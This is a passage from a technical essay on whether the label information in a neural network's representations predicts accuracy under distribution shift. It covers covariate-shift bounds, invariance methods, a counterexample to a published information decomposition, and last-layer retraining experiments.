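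High label information doesn't guarantee that a representation will do better under shift than one with none. Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, compare a representation chosen on one source of data with a constant one, which has the same value for every input and so has zero label information. They prove, under mild conditions, that for every new setting outside the range of the source data where the chosen representation does better, there are many where it does strictly worse.

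### Zhang and Bottou's version

A related argument concerns comparisons between representations. Zhang and Bottou (2023), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, reject mutual information as a way to compare them, because a layer that simply copies its input maximises it. They use the lowest expected loss that a linear classifier can reach on a set of features Φ under a distribution P, written C*_P(Φ). With cross-entropy as the loss, this is the quantity H_V(Y | Z) from the definition of usable information, with linear classifiers as the family V. Two sets of features carry equivalent information under P if

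C*_P(Φ₁) = C*_P(Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂) = C*_P(Φ₂),

which means that neither set adds anything to the other.

Zhang and Bottou prove that any two representations that reach the lowest possible loss on the training distribution P carry equivalent information under P. Pooling their features can neither increase the loss nor reduce it below the minimum, so the pooled features have the same loss as each representation alone. But this equivalence is defined under P and may fail under another distribution Q. Suppose all the training photographs with grass were taken in daylight and all those without grass at night. A network that encodes only grass and a network that encodes only daylight then carry equivalent information. In a new place where every photograph is taken in daylight, the second network's representation carries no information about the label, while the first's may remain useful.

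To see whether this happens in practice, they trained ten copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the same data, changing only the random seed. They joined the copies' final representations and compared the result with a single network four times as wide. On ImageNet, the large photograph collection used for training, the ten copies reached 78.4% accuracy and the wide network 78.5%. They then trained new linear classifiers on both representations to identify species in the iNaturalist 2018 dataset. The ten copies reached 49.7% and the wide network 38.7%, although the wide network had about 60% more parameters.

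Higher ID accuracy can also accompany worse transfer. Zhang and Bottou trained a smaller network on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Weight decay raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9%. They then trained linear classifiers on the frozen representations for CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Accuracy was only 29.2% for the network trained with weight decay, compared with 49.7% for the one trained without it. For transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, weight decay lowered accuracy by only three points.

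Both experiments change the set of labels, which is a harsher shift than most developers face. They also use labelled data from the new task, so they measure the representation rather than the original head. A third experiment, on the Camelyon17 dataset, is closer to the usual case. The dataset contains tissue images from five hospitals, and the task at each hospital is to detect tumours. Zhang and Bottou trained on three hospitals and tested on another. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 66.6%, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points over five runs. Starting from the joined representations of 20 networks gave 76.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The spread in ordinary training suggests that the training data do not determine which features a network uses, and that the choice of features affects accuracy at a new hospital.

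### A guarantee when the shift is limited

All these negative results allow the new distribution to differ from the old one in ways that make ID measurements irrelevant. Two restrictions prevent this. The label must depend on Z in the same way before and after the shift, so that Q(y | z) = P(y | z), where P is the training distribution and Q the new one. And no value of Z may become more than B times as likely, so that Q(z) ≤ B·P(z). Let e(z) be the probability that the head is wrong when the representation has the value z. The head always gives the same output for the same z, so e(z) does not change either, and

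OOD error = Σ Q(z) e(z) ≤ B Σ P(z) e(z) = B × ID error.

The uncertainty about the label at each z doesn't change either, so replacing e(z) with H(Y | Z = z) gives

H_Q(Y | Z) ≤ B × H_P(Y | Z).

If B, the largest ratio of new to old probability, is 5, a network with 2% error on ID data has at most 10% error on OOD data. *Help Me Help You* (2024) includes B in a more general theory of transfer between distributions.

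Label information on ID data constrains performance under shift through the inequality for H(Y | Z). Suppose a network classifies ten equally common classes with 99% accuracy and has 3.21 bits of label information, the minimum for that accuracy. The remaining uncertainty is 0.11 bits, so with B = 5 it is at most about 0.56 bits after the shift. The lowest possible error rate is never more than half the remaining uncertainty in bits, so some head would have an error rate of at most 28%. Under the same assumptions, the ID error of 1% gives a much tighter bound of 5%, which applies to the head the network already has. A developer who accepts the assumptions therefore has little reason to use label information instead of ID error.

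The running example shows how much the guarantee depends on a stable relation between Z and the label. If Z contains only C, that relation is stable and Z's two values stay equally common, so B is 1 and the guarantee of at most 10% error is exactly right. If Z contains only S, the two values also stay equally common and B is again 1. The guarantee would be at most 5% error if the relation to the label were stable, but the actual error is 95%. A developer comparing unlabelled activations from before and after the shift would find no difference. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) warns against training networks to make activations look alike across settings, because the distributions of Z can match even when the label depends on Z differently.

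Bounding the ratio for inputs and labels together removes the need for the stability assumption. In the example, cases where S and Y differ make up 5% of the training data and 95% of the new data, a ratio of 19. The bound is then 19 × 5% = 95%, which is correct but gives no reassurance. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) makes a weaker assumption of the same kind, that no event with probability zero under the training distribution has positive probability under the new one. This assumption allows a formal link between the distributions but does not limit how much worse a model can get.

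A bound that Zhao attributes to Ben-David and colleagues handles instability differently. Under this bound, the OOD error is at most the sum of the ID error, a measure of how far the input distributions differ, and the lowest combined error that a single rule can achieve on both distributions. For a head that uses C and S, these terms are 0.05, 0.72 and 0.20, so the bound is 97%, close to the actual error of 95%. The second term requires unlabelled data from the new setting, and the third requires labels from it.

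### Where the errors fall

The factor of B is the worst case, and a network may do better depending on where its errors lie. Suppose again that B is 5 and the ID error is 2%. If the head is wrong 2% of the time at every value of Z, no change in the frequencies of those values can raise its error. If all its errors fall within one fifth of the data, where it is wrong 10% of the time, a shift that leaves only that fifth raises the error to 10%.

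Label information is higher in the more vulnerable network here. With two equally common classes and a head that makes the best use of Z, the network with evenly spread errors has 1 − h(0.02) = 0.86 bits, and the one with concentrated errors has 1 − 0.2 × h(0.1) = 0.91 bits. Concentrated errors leave less uncertainty about the label because the representation separates hard cases from easy ones, but they also make the network more vulnerable if hard cases become more common.

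Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, show how to measure this exposure with ID data alone. A developer chooses attributes of the data, such as patients' age and race, and a minimum share α. The method finds the average loss in the worst subpopulation that is defined by those attributes and makes up at least α of the data. An attribute value can be at most 1/α times as common in such a subpopulation as in the full data, so α = 20% corresponds to B = 5. The method trains a model to predict the loss from the attributes, then averages over the worst share α, with a correction for the model's errors. In a dataset on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, they show that combinations of age and race reveal large differences in error that neither attribute shows alone. The method covers changes in how common different cases are, but it would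 not cover a reversal of S unless the attributes included both S and the label.

### How restrictive a bounded ratio is

A value of B = 5 is very restrictive when there are many activations. Suppose that the activations are independent and that each is on 50% of the time in training and 60% of the time after the shift. Each activation that is on multiplies the ratio by 1.2. If nine activations are all on, the ratio is 1.2⁹ ≈ 5.2, which already exceeds B. If 512 are all on, it is about 10⁴⁰.

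*Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) examines the same assumption in medicine and social science, where researchers compare treated and untreated people. A fixed limit on the ratio also limits the total divergence between the groups, however many variables the researchers record. Here, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old is the average of log₂ of the ratio under Q, so it can't exceed log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits. With 512 activations, each can add less than 0.005 bits on average to the divergence from the earlier ones. D'Amour and colleagues note that if the variables are normally distributed and the groups differ at all, the ratio can't have both an upper limit and a lower limit above zero.

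The assumption is more plausible if the shift affects only a few underlying factors. D'Amour and colleagues show that if a short summary of the variables captures every difference between the groups, it is enough to bound the ratio for the summary. A representation can also reduce B by discarding detail, because the ratio for a value of Z is an average of the ratios for the inputs that produce it. But discarding detail may also make the label's dependence on Z less stable under the shift, for example if a network encodes the grass in an image but not the cow.

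Some guarantees survive without a largest ratio. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022) observes that the ratio is often unbounded in practice, and replaces the limit on its largest value with a limit V² on the average of its square under the training distribution. For classification errors, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

OOD error ≤ √(V² × ID error).

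With V² = 5 and 2% in-distribution error, the limit is 32% instead of 10%. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) likewise finds that whether performance transfers depends on how often the density ratio takes very large values.

The theorem of Ruan and colleagues does not require B. They assume that the best prediction for each input and the set of best predictions are both the same in every setting. Under these assumptions, a representation is optimal exactly when it keeps what is needed for prediction and takes the same set of possible values in every setting. They can ignore how often each value occurs because their idealised learner has access to the entire source distribution and makes the best prediction at every value, however rare. A real head may have learned almost nothing about rare values, and B limits how much this can matter.

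### Why more label information can mean more error

Much of the theory of stability in a representation comes from Federici and colleagues. They measure a model's error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its predicted label probabilities from the true ones given the whole input. For a deterministic encoder, the error on test data is

test error = I_test(X;Y | Z) + D_test,

where I_test(X;Y | Z) is the label information in the input that the encoder discards, and D_test is the mismatch between the head's probabilities and the true P(Y | Z) after the shift. The table applies this to the running example, where C and S together are the input and each head gives the correct probabilities for the training data.

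| Representation | ID label information | Discarded label information after the shift | Head's mismatch after the shift | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and S | 0.83 bits | 0 bits | 1.94 bits | 1.94 bits |
| S only | 0.71 bits | 0.12 bits | 3.82 bits | 3.94 bits |
| C only | 0.53 bits | 0.30 bits | 0 bits | 0.30 bits |

The representation with the least ID label information has by far the lowest error after the shift. Discarding S loses 0.30 bits of useful information but removes a mismatch of 1.94 bits.

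Federici and colleagues prove that something like this must happen whenever there is concept shift given the input. For any model,

training error + test error ≥ I(Y;T | X) / (1 − α),

where I(Y;T | X) is the concept shift, as before, and α here is the smaller of the shares that training and test data make up. In the example, with equal shares, the right-hand side is 0.60 bits. A model that fits the training distribution perfectly therefore has at least 0.60 bits of test error, and the full representation has 1.94. To do better, a model has to give up some of the fit to the training data, for instance by discarding label information. But discarding information is not sufficient, and losing C instead of S roughly doubles the error.

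They also give a positive result that complements the guarantee above. At any value z that occurs in both distributions, the head's error in fitting the training data at z and the concept shift that remains at z together limit the mismatch between the head and the true label probabilities after the shift. If both are zero, there is no mismatch. Label information doesn't appear in this bound and matters only for the other part of the error, which comes from the information that the encoder discards.

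Their experiments use coloured handwritten digits, where colour predicts the label better in training than in testing. In three versions of the dataset, a model that used only the digit had a lower test cross-entropy than one that used only the colour or the whole picture. They also trained networks to compress their input without giving them the source of each picture. Whether such a network discarded the colour, the digit or the writing style depended on its architecture, so compression alone did not reliably remove the spurious feature.

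### The assumptions and how to test them

Any argument from ID measurements to OOD performance requires most of the following assumptions.

| Assumption | Can ID data test it? | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| The label depends on Z in the same way after the shift | No | A head with 95% accuracy can fall to 5% |
| No value of Z becomes more than B times as likely | No | Rare errors become common, or unfamiliar values appear |
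| The head uses nothing except Z | Yes, from the network's design | The error at a given z can change even if the label's dependence on Z is stable |
| The ID error or H(Y \| Z) is accurate | Yes, with enough held-out examples | The bound multiplies the measurement error by B |
| The head uses the label information in Z | Yes, by comparing it with a probe | High label information coexists with poor accuracy |
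| The labels stay about equally varied | No | Label information falls even if accuracy does not |

The last assumption matters only for conclusions about information. If cows appear in 1% of the new photographs, H(Y) is 0.08 bits, and the activations can't carry more information than that about the label, however good the network is.

ID data can test the assumptions about the model and the measurement, but not those about the new setting. Data from several environments can provide evidence on stability if the environments differ in the relevant way. Unlabelled data from the new setting can help test an assumed limit on B. If B is at most 5, no classifier given equal numbers of old and new activations can tell them apart with more than 1 − 1/(2 × 5) = 90% accuracy, a limit similar to one that D'Amour and colleagues prove. Higher accuracy therefore shows that B is larger than 5, but lower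 accuracy doesn't confirm the limit, because the classifier may be poor. Zhao describes a more ambitious approach, in which a learner is given labelled training data and unlabelled new data, and must either produce a predictor with low error or reject the new data.

Zhao also criticises the habit of naming a shift without checking whether the part assumed to stay fixed does so. A developer who calls the move to a new hospital "covariate shift" has assumed the stability in the table's first row, possibly without noticing. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) states that labelled source data suffice on their own only if every mapping from inputs to features that allows optimal classification on the source also aligns the source and the new setting correctly. A single shortcut that works perfectly on the source can violate this condition.

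### The shifts that actually occur

A defender of label information can reply that developers don't face every conceivable shift. Spurious features may usually become slightly less reliable rather than reverse, and an indicator that works for the shifts that occur would be useful even if someone can construct a counterexample. Garg and colleagues accept a version of this argument. Alongside their impossibility result, they present a method that predicts accuracy from unlabelled data, and report that it works well on many real and artificial shifts, although it must fail on some others.

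There is also evidence that features useful on ID data tend to help elsewhere. Reddy and colleagues describe a study by Nastl and Hardt of 16 tabular datasets, in which models that used every available variable did better on both ID and OOD data than models restricted to plausible causes of the outcome. If reversals like that of S were common in such data, the additional variables should often have hurt OOD performance.

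Reddy and colleagues attribute the result to unrecorded factors that influence both the inputs and the label, with the additional variables acting as proxies for those factors. The same explanation also predicts failures. In one of their simulations, the outcome rises with the input within every environment, but a regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope because the unrecorded factor differs between environments. Whether more label information helps therefore depends on what the additional variables stand for, which is a property of the data source and cannot be determined by measuring the network.

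Suppose, in the running example, that S reverses in a fraction r of deployments, with its match falling from 95% to 5%. A network that follows S then has an average accuracy of (95 − 90r)%, and a network that follows C has 90%. The network that follows S has more label information, and it is better on average if r is below 1/18.

An average over deployments may be the right criterion for a company that installs a model in hundreds of places and can withdraw it from the few where it fails, but it is a poor one for a single hospital. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) examines a model that predicts illness partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. In the worst shift within the paper's limits, sick patients become less likely to get the test and healthy ones more likely. Few hospitals would deliberately adopt such a policy, but if a hospital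 started testing everyone on admission, test orders would no longer help predict illness.

The reply thus replaces an assumption about one shift with an assumption about a population of shifts. Experiments can test the second assumption by measuring label information in many networks and comparing it with their accuracy across many real shifts. A positive result would support using the indicator for new shifts that resemble those tested, but the developer would still have to judge whether a new shift is similar enough.

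## Using several environments to test whether information is stable

A developer can't tell from a single source of data that a feature's relation to the label will change, but may see it already changing across several sources. Suppose that each training example comes with a variable E, its environment, which names the hospital, state or pasture it came from. The developer can then estimate three further quantities.

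I(Z;Y | E) is the information the representation Z carries about the label within an environment, averaged over the environments. I(Z;E | Y) is the information Z carries about the environment among examples with the same label, such as how much the representations of cows differ between pastures. I(Y;E | Z) is the information the label adds about the environment once Z is known. It is zero exactly when the label probabilities given Z are the same in every environment, so it measures concept shift between the training environments. With only one environment, the first quantity reduces to I(Z;Y) and the other two are zero.

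The table gives all three, in bits, for single features in two equally large environments where half the labels are "cow".

| Feature | Match with the label in each environment | I(Z;Y \| E) | I(Z;E \| Y) | I(Y;E \| Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature | 90% and 90% | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| Spurious, nearly constant | 95% and 93% | 0.67 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Spurious, variable | 95% and 75% | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
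| Spurious, reversing | 95% and 5% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Label information within environments is no safer an indicator than ordinary label information, because the reversing feature has the highest value. The last two columns show the reversal, but they give almost no warning about the second feature, even if it reverses later in deployment. That feature's 0.001 bits would be hard to detect in a real layer, because the better estimators were off by about 0.03 bits on photographs with 512 activations.

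### What invariance methods try to remove

The last two columns agree only because cows are equally common in both environments. Suppose the core feature still matches the label 90% of the time for cows and non-cows alike, but cows make up half the photographs in one environment and a tenth in the other. I(Z;E | Y) remains zero because cows look the same in both environments. I(Y;E | Z) rises to 0.06 bits, as high as for the variable spurious feature above, because a cow-like shape is less likely to be a cow where cows are rare. If only the mix of inputs changes instead, I(Y;E | Z) can be zero while I(Z;E | Y) is positive.

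Invariance methods train a model to bring one of these two quantities close to zero, in the hope that what is stable across the training environments will be stable elsewhere. *A robust assessment for invariant representations* (2024) calls a representation invariant if a single classifier on top of it is optimal in every environment. For a yes-or-no label, this means that any value of Z found in several environments gives the same probability of "yes" in each, so I(Y;E | Z) = 0. *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (2021) aims at the same condition, but presents it as a consequence of Z staying the same across environments for a given label. In the example with rare cows, Z does stay the same for a given label, but I(Y;E | Z) is not zero.

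A simpler approach is to give the activations the same overall distribution in every environment, so that I(Z;E) = 0. *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization* (2021) argues that this is the wrong goal when the proportions of the labels differ between environments. For example, a good cow detector should fire less often where cows are rarer. The paper also warns that stricter matching can overfit the training environments and leave a substantial error in the new one.

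*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) points out that a representation that maps every input to the same value may satisfy the invariance constraint, so training also has to reward useful predictions. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) notes that with only one environment, the invariance principle reduces to ordinary training. It also restates a condition under which invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method that seeks a single classifier optimal in every environment, provably finds features that generalise to all environments. The condition requires more than d − r + d/r training environments, where d is the number of dimensions and r is a parameter called the degree. For d = 10 and r = 2, that is more than 13 environments, which must also differ from one another in sufficiently varied ways.

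### The decomposition in *When Shift Happens*

Reddy and colleagues combine these quantities in the May 2025 preprint of *When Shift Happens* to explain why ordinary training often matches or beats invariance methods. They start from I(Y;Ŷ), the mutual information between the correct label Y and the model's prediction Ŷ, which they call predictive information.

The derivation uses only the chain rule. The head computes Ŷ from Z, so Ŷ can't add anything about Y once Z is known, and the label information in Z splits into the part that reaches the prediction and the part that doesn't:

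I(Y;Ŷ) = I(Z;Y) − I(Z;Y | Ŷ).

The next step brings in the environment. Expanding the information that Z and E jointly carry about Y in two orders gives

I(Z;Y) = I(Z;Y | E) + I(Y;E) − I(Y;E | Z),

and the same procedure with Y and Z exchanged gives

I(Z;Y) = I(Z;Y | E) + I(Z;E) − I(Z;E | Y).

Reddy and colleagues average the two:

I(Y;Ŷ) = I(Z;Y | E) − I(Z;Y | Ŷ) + ½ [I(Y;E) − I(Y;E | Z) + I(Z;E) − I(Z;E | Y)].

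They call I(Z;Y | E) conditional informativeness and I(Z;Y | Ŷ) the residual. The terms in the bracket are, in order, label shift, concept shift, feature shift and variation. The formula is exact, but the averaging is unnecessary because label shift minus concept shift always equals feature shift minus variation. Both differences equal I(Z;Y) − I(Z;Y | E).

The paper's main theoretical claim is that the whole bracketed expression is zero if a hidden factor U influences both the inputs and the label, the environments differ in U, and either the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs. Predictive information would then equal conditional informativeness minus the residual, and a model should learn the relationships specific to each environment instead of discarding them.

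For inputs that cause the label, the proof requires that variation is at least as large as feature shift and that label shift is at least as large as concept shift. But feature shift minus variation equals label shift minus concept shift. The first inequality holds only if this difference is at most zero, and the second only if it is at least zero, so both hold only when it is exactly zero. The proof for labels that cause the inputs uses the reversed inequalities and has the same problem.

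### A counterexample with three bits

Let U be a fair coin flip, and let the environment E equal U. Let X be a bit that matches U 60% of the time. Let Y = X xor U, which is 0 if X and U are equal and 1 if they differ, and let Z = X. U influences X and Y, and X influences Y, as the theorem requires.

Y is 1 in 40% of cases in both environments, so label shift, I(Y;E), is 0. Knowing X alone leaves 60–40 odds on Y, but X and the environment together determine Y. Concept shift, I(Y;E | Z), is therefore h(0.4) = 0.97 bits, so the inequality that requires label shift to be larger than concept shift fails by 0.97 bits.

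The simplified formula fails by the same amount. Within each environment X determines Y, so conditional informativeness is 0.97 bits, the highest value possible for this label. X alone gives no information about Y, so the residual and the true predictive information are both 0. No head can do better than answering 0 every time, which is right in 60% of cases. An indicator built on the simplified formula would give this useless representation a perfect score.

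Concept shift can be large even when label shift is only close to zero. If X matches U 60% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, label shift is 0.008 bits and concept shift is 0.93 bits. In this example, Y equals X in one environment and the opposite of X in the other, which is how the reversing spurious feature behaves.

The error is to infer amounts of information from a causal diagram, which shows which variables can depend on each other but not how strongly. Reddy and colleagues argue that knowing Z partly blocks the flow of information from E to Y through the inputs. But U still influences Y directly, and knowing X can make U more informative about Y. Their simulations also conflict with the theorem, which says that variation is never smaller than feature shift. In synthetic data with exactly the required structure, they report that variation stayed at zero while feature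 shift grew as they added covariates.

*When Shifts Happen*, the slides for a 2026 conference talk by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, still presents the simplification as a theorem with the same inequalities. *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, a follow-up from the same group (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026), argues that boosting, which combines many small decision trees, succeeds under hidden shifts because it implicitly finds stable environments. Its slides reuse the simplified formula and introduce a new criterion. A model meets this criterion if its errors reveal little about the environment once its prediction is known. Testing this requires predictions, labels and environments, but no activations.

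Part of the original argument still holds despite the counterexample. Conditional informativeness measures how well a predictor could do if it knew which environment it was in, and a model can sometimes infer this. In the simulation where a regression on pooled data found a negative slope instead of a positive one, Reddy and colleagues recovered the positive slope by adding summary statistics of X for each environment, such as the mean and quantiles, to the regression's inputs. Adding a covariate that stood in for the hidden factor improved the predictions further. High conditional informativeness can therefore indicate that a model would work if the developer gave it better information about its environment.

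### Five methods on eight datasets

Reddy and colleagues trained five kinds of model on eight datasets from TableShift, a benchmark of tabular data with real shifts. The datasets cover hospital readmission, food stamps, income, public health coverage, unemployment, diabetes, hypertension and a tutoring system called ASSISTments. XGBoost, a boosting method, and a plain neural network (MLP) pool the environments. Group DRO minimises the loss in the worst group, VREX penalises differences in loss between environments, and IRM seeks the single classifier described above. They averaged over five random choices of settings for each method and dataset.

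| Method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | How often conditional informativeness rose with more covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 85.2% | 77.0% | 89% |
| MLP | 83.6% | 73.3% | 75% |
| Group DRO | 78.4% | 72.3% | 69% |
| IRM | 71.2% | 64.9% | 78% |
| VREX | 59.7% | 63.1% | 64% |

On the six datasets with more than one training environment, conditional informativeness minus the residual rose with both ID and OOD accuracy, and XGBoost had the highest value. The paper gives no correlation coefficient for this relationship. With only five methods, even a perfect ranking would be weak evidence. The methods also rank in the same order by ID accuracy as by OOD accuracy, with a correlation of 0.94, so the measurement inside the model could not improve on the ranking by ID accuracy.

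This redundancy follows from the theory. If the simplification holds, the difference equals I(Y;Ŷ), which a developer can calculate from a table of predicted and correct labels without examining the model's internals. That quantity should rise with accuracy on the same data, except in a classifier that is mostly wrong.

Some of the spread between methods also comes from failed training. In a second experiment, three methods were tuned on five datasets using ID validation accuracy. The MLP averaged 83.7% on ID data and 80.9% on OOD data, Group DRO 82.5% and 79.6%, and IRM 67.7% and 65.5%. On the diabetes data, the MLP's ID accuracy was 87.7%, while IRM's was 42.5%, with a standard deviation of 36.5 points over five random seeds. Almost any measure of what a model has learned would separate such failed runs from successful ones.

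XGBoost is also hard to compare with neural networks because it has no layer of activations. Reddy and colleagues instead used its raw output scores together with SHAP values, which divide each prediction into contributions from the input variables. For the networks, they used the layer before the head. XGBoost's higher value could partly reflect this difference in how Z was defined.

The last column of the table comes from an experiment with three nested sets of covariates, containing those that clearly cause the outcome, those that arguably do, and all available ones. XGBoost's OOD accuracy rose from 69.9% to 76.7% and then 77.0%. According to the main text, the percentages show how often conditional informativeness rises when accuracy improves. However, the formal definition in the appendix ignores accuracy and counts only how often conditional informativeness rises when the set of covariates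 grows. Adding covariates can never reduce the label information within an environment, so frequent rises are expected whether or not accuracy improves. IRM has the second-highest percentage and the second-lowest accuracy.

### Does the measure use the test environment?

According to the appendix, Reddy and colleagues estimated the information terms on up to 20,000 ID test examples and up to 20,000 OOD test examples. They plot the two sets of results separately. The OOD estimates are not intrinsic because they use labels from the test environments.

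The ID estimates qualify if the developer has recorded the environments. But the paper doesn't test whether these estimates predict OOD accuracy better than ID accuracy does, which is the relevant comparison.

The estimates of how much the raw data shift also include the test environments. The paper reports label shifts of 0.18 for the hypertension dataset and 0.26 for ASSISTments. Each dataset has only one training environment, so E can vary only if the calculation includes the test data.

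### Concept-shift estimates above the maximum

These estimates of shift in the raw data have a more serious problem. The labels in all eight datasets are yes-or-no, so I(Y;E | X) cannot exceed 1 bit. Seven of the eight reported values are close to 2. The chain rule provides a second check, because it requires

I(Y;E) − I(Y;E | X) = I(X;E) − I(X;E | Y).

For food stamps, the left side is 0.030 − 2.118 = −2.09 and the right side is 0.108 − 0.126 = −0.02. The table compares each reported concept shift with the value that the other three estimates imply.

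| Dataset | Reported I(Y;E \| X) | Value implied by the other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 2.03 | 0.08 |
| Food stamps | 2.12 | 0.05 |
| Income | 2.06 | 0.10 |
| Public coverage | 1.95 | 0.42 |
| Unemployment | 2.01 | 0.02 |
| Diabetes | 2.13 | 0.06 |
| Hypertension | 1.88 | 0.24 |
| ASSISTments | 0.37 | 0.25 |

A different unit can't explain the discrepancy, because the maximum in nats is lower, at 0.69, and the identity holds in any unit. The published code of Reddy and colleagues uses the *Non-parametric Entropy Estimation Toolbox*. The documentation of skfeature, a software library with the same functions, lists base 2 (bits) as the default.

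The estimator is a more likely cause. The toolbox implements nearest-neighbour methods mainly for continuous variables and has separate functions for discrete ones. According to its documentation, the continuous estimators do poorly when variables are strongly related. Labels and environment codes take only a few values, so treating them as continuous could produce impossible results. Reddy and colleagues report standard deviations of at most 0.004 for these concept shifts over ten random subsets, and a statistical test confirming that the shifts differ from zero, but neither check would reveal an error that recurs in every subset.

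The faulty column doesn't invalidate the comparison of the five methods, because that comparison uses learned representations instead of raw inputs. The appendix describes label shift and concept shift as similar in size for these representations, as the simplification predicts. But conditional informativeness and the residual come from the same toolbox, so they need the same checks against the chain rule and the maximum of 1 bit before anyone relies on their size.

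If the other three columns are roughly right, the simplification also holds to within about 0.05 bits for the raw inputs of these datasets. Reddy and colleagues take such small discrepancies as a sign of hidden factors. But the discrepancies would also be small if the environments barely differed, because all four shift terms would then be close to zero.

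## Information that is present but not used, and information that moves

A model can have high label information and poor OOD accuracy even when its activations contain everything needed for a good prediction. The head may give the useful information too little weight. The useful information may be present in an earlier layer but partly lost before the last one. Or the label may still be decodable after the shift, but from a different direction in activation space, so weights fitted to ID data no longer work. Researchers can test for each of these, but most of the tests need labels from the new setting.

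### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* how much information a head can leave unused. They trained ordinary networks on data with a known spurious feature, then discarded the head and fitted a new linear one to the frozen activations. For the new head they used a small held-out set with equal numbers of every combination of label and spurious feature, so that the spurious feature no longer predicted the label.

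Waterbirds, one of the datasets Kirichenko and colleagues use, consists of pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, and the rarest combination has 56 images. They report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and spurious feature the model handles worst. This is the accuracy the model would have after a shift that left only that combination.

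| Dataset and task | Spurious feature | Worst-group accuracy, old head → new head | ID accuracy, old head → new head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, type of bird | background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA, blond hair | gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI, relation between two sentences | negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | mention of a demographic group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

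The old and new heads use the same activations, so label information is identical for both models, even though their worst-group accuracy on CelebA differs by 41 percentage points. ID accuracy is also misleading here, because it fell on all four datasets.

In a harder test, Kirichenko and colleagues used composite images like those of Murali and colleagues, with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a second picture that was the core feature. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the network's worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new linear classifier on the network's activations could still identify the lower picture accurately if that picture was another digit or an item of clothing. For photographs of cars or trucks, this worked only when the digit differed from the label in at least 1% of the training images.

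The head can still give some weight to the core feature, so saying it "ignores" that feature is slightly too strong. One network, trained on a version of Waterbirds in which every background matched the bird type, had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on ordinary test images, where the background outweighed the bird. With its original head, the same network reached 94% on birds against plain grey.

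Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) then used the same procedure to compare training methods in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. On Waterbirds, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.8%, and group DRO, which minimises the loss in the worst group, gave 90.6%. With new heads, ordinary training reached 91.1% and group DRO reached 90%, so group DRO's advantage came almost entirely from a better head. However, Waterbirds is an easy case. A network trained only on ImageNet reached 88.2% with a new head, so most of the useful features were there before training on Waterbirds began.

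Izmailov and colleagues also trained 236 models of many designs on four image datasets. On three of the four, worst-group accuracy with a new head rose almost linearly with ID accuracy. The relationship was weaker with the original heads, and many Waterbirds models scored about 20% on the worst group regardless of their ID accuracy. On CelebA, training without weight decay gave the lowest worst-group accuracy with the original head but the highest with a new one. A measurement on ID data may therefore be a better guide to how well a representation could work with a new head than to how the existing model will perform.

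### What makes retraining work

Some later studies reported that retraining the head helped even when the held-out data had the same imbalance as the training data. If so, a developer could recover the core feature using ID data alone. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found no improvement over ordinary training when the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set. Worst-group accuracy rose sharply when the held-out set was better balanced. Their measurements did not support their initial hypothesis that activations cluster by class on the training data but not on held-out data, which would bias only the original head.

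Training a new head therefore requires data in which the spurious feature predicts the label less well, and a developer usually has to know the spurious feature to assemble such data. One variant partly avoids this requirement by giving more weight to examples that the original model gets wrong. Hill and colleagues conclude that it works by implicitly balancing the groups. It can do so only if the ID data include some examples that break the correlation.

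A new head also can't separate features the network has already mixed. Many image networks end by averaging each activation over all positions in the image. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) studies this step using images that place a digit (the spurious feature) beside a CIFAR-10 photograph (the core feature). Chew and Wang replaced one part of the image at a time and recorded how much the output changed. The core part accounted for 69.9% of the total change in the original network and 81.6% after they retrained the head on balanced data.

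Before the averaging, the same activation often responded to the photograph in one position and to the digit in another. A measurement taken after the averaging would have missed this separation. Chew and Wang replaced the plain average with a learned weighting of positions, trained together with a new head on the balanced data. The core part's share then rose to 95.2%, close to the 95.6% of a network trained without the spurious correlation.

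### Comparing what a probe decodes with what the head uses

The gap between available and used information can be expressed in the same units as label information. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, define two scores for this purpose. They study language models, where the label is the next token (a word or part of a word), but the definitions carry over to any classifier. Both scores start from L₀, the cross-entropy of a baseline that sees no activations and always predicts the overall label frequencies:

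decodable information = L₀ − L_probe

used information = L₀ − L_head

gap = L_head − L_probe.

L_probe is the held-out cross-entropy of a linear probe on the chosen layer, so the decodable score estimates the usable information for linear probes. L_head is the cross-entropy of the model's own output layer applied to the same activations, with no additional fitting. At the last layer, L_head is the model's ordinary test loss, so computing the used score there requires no access to the activations.

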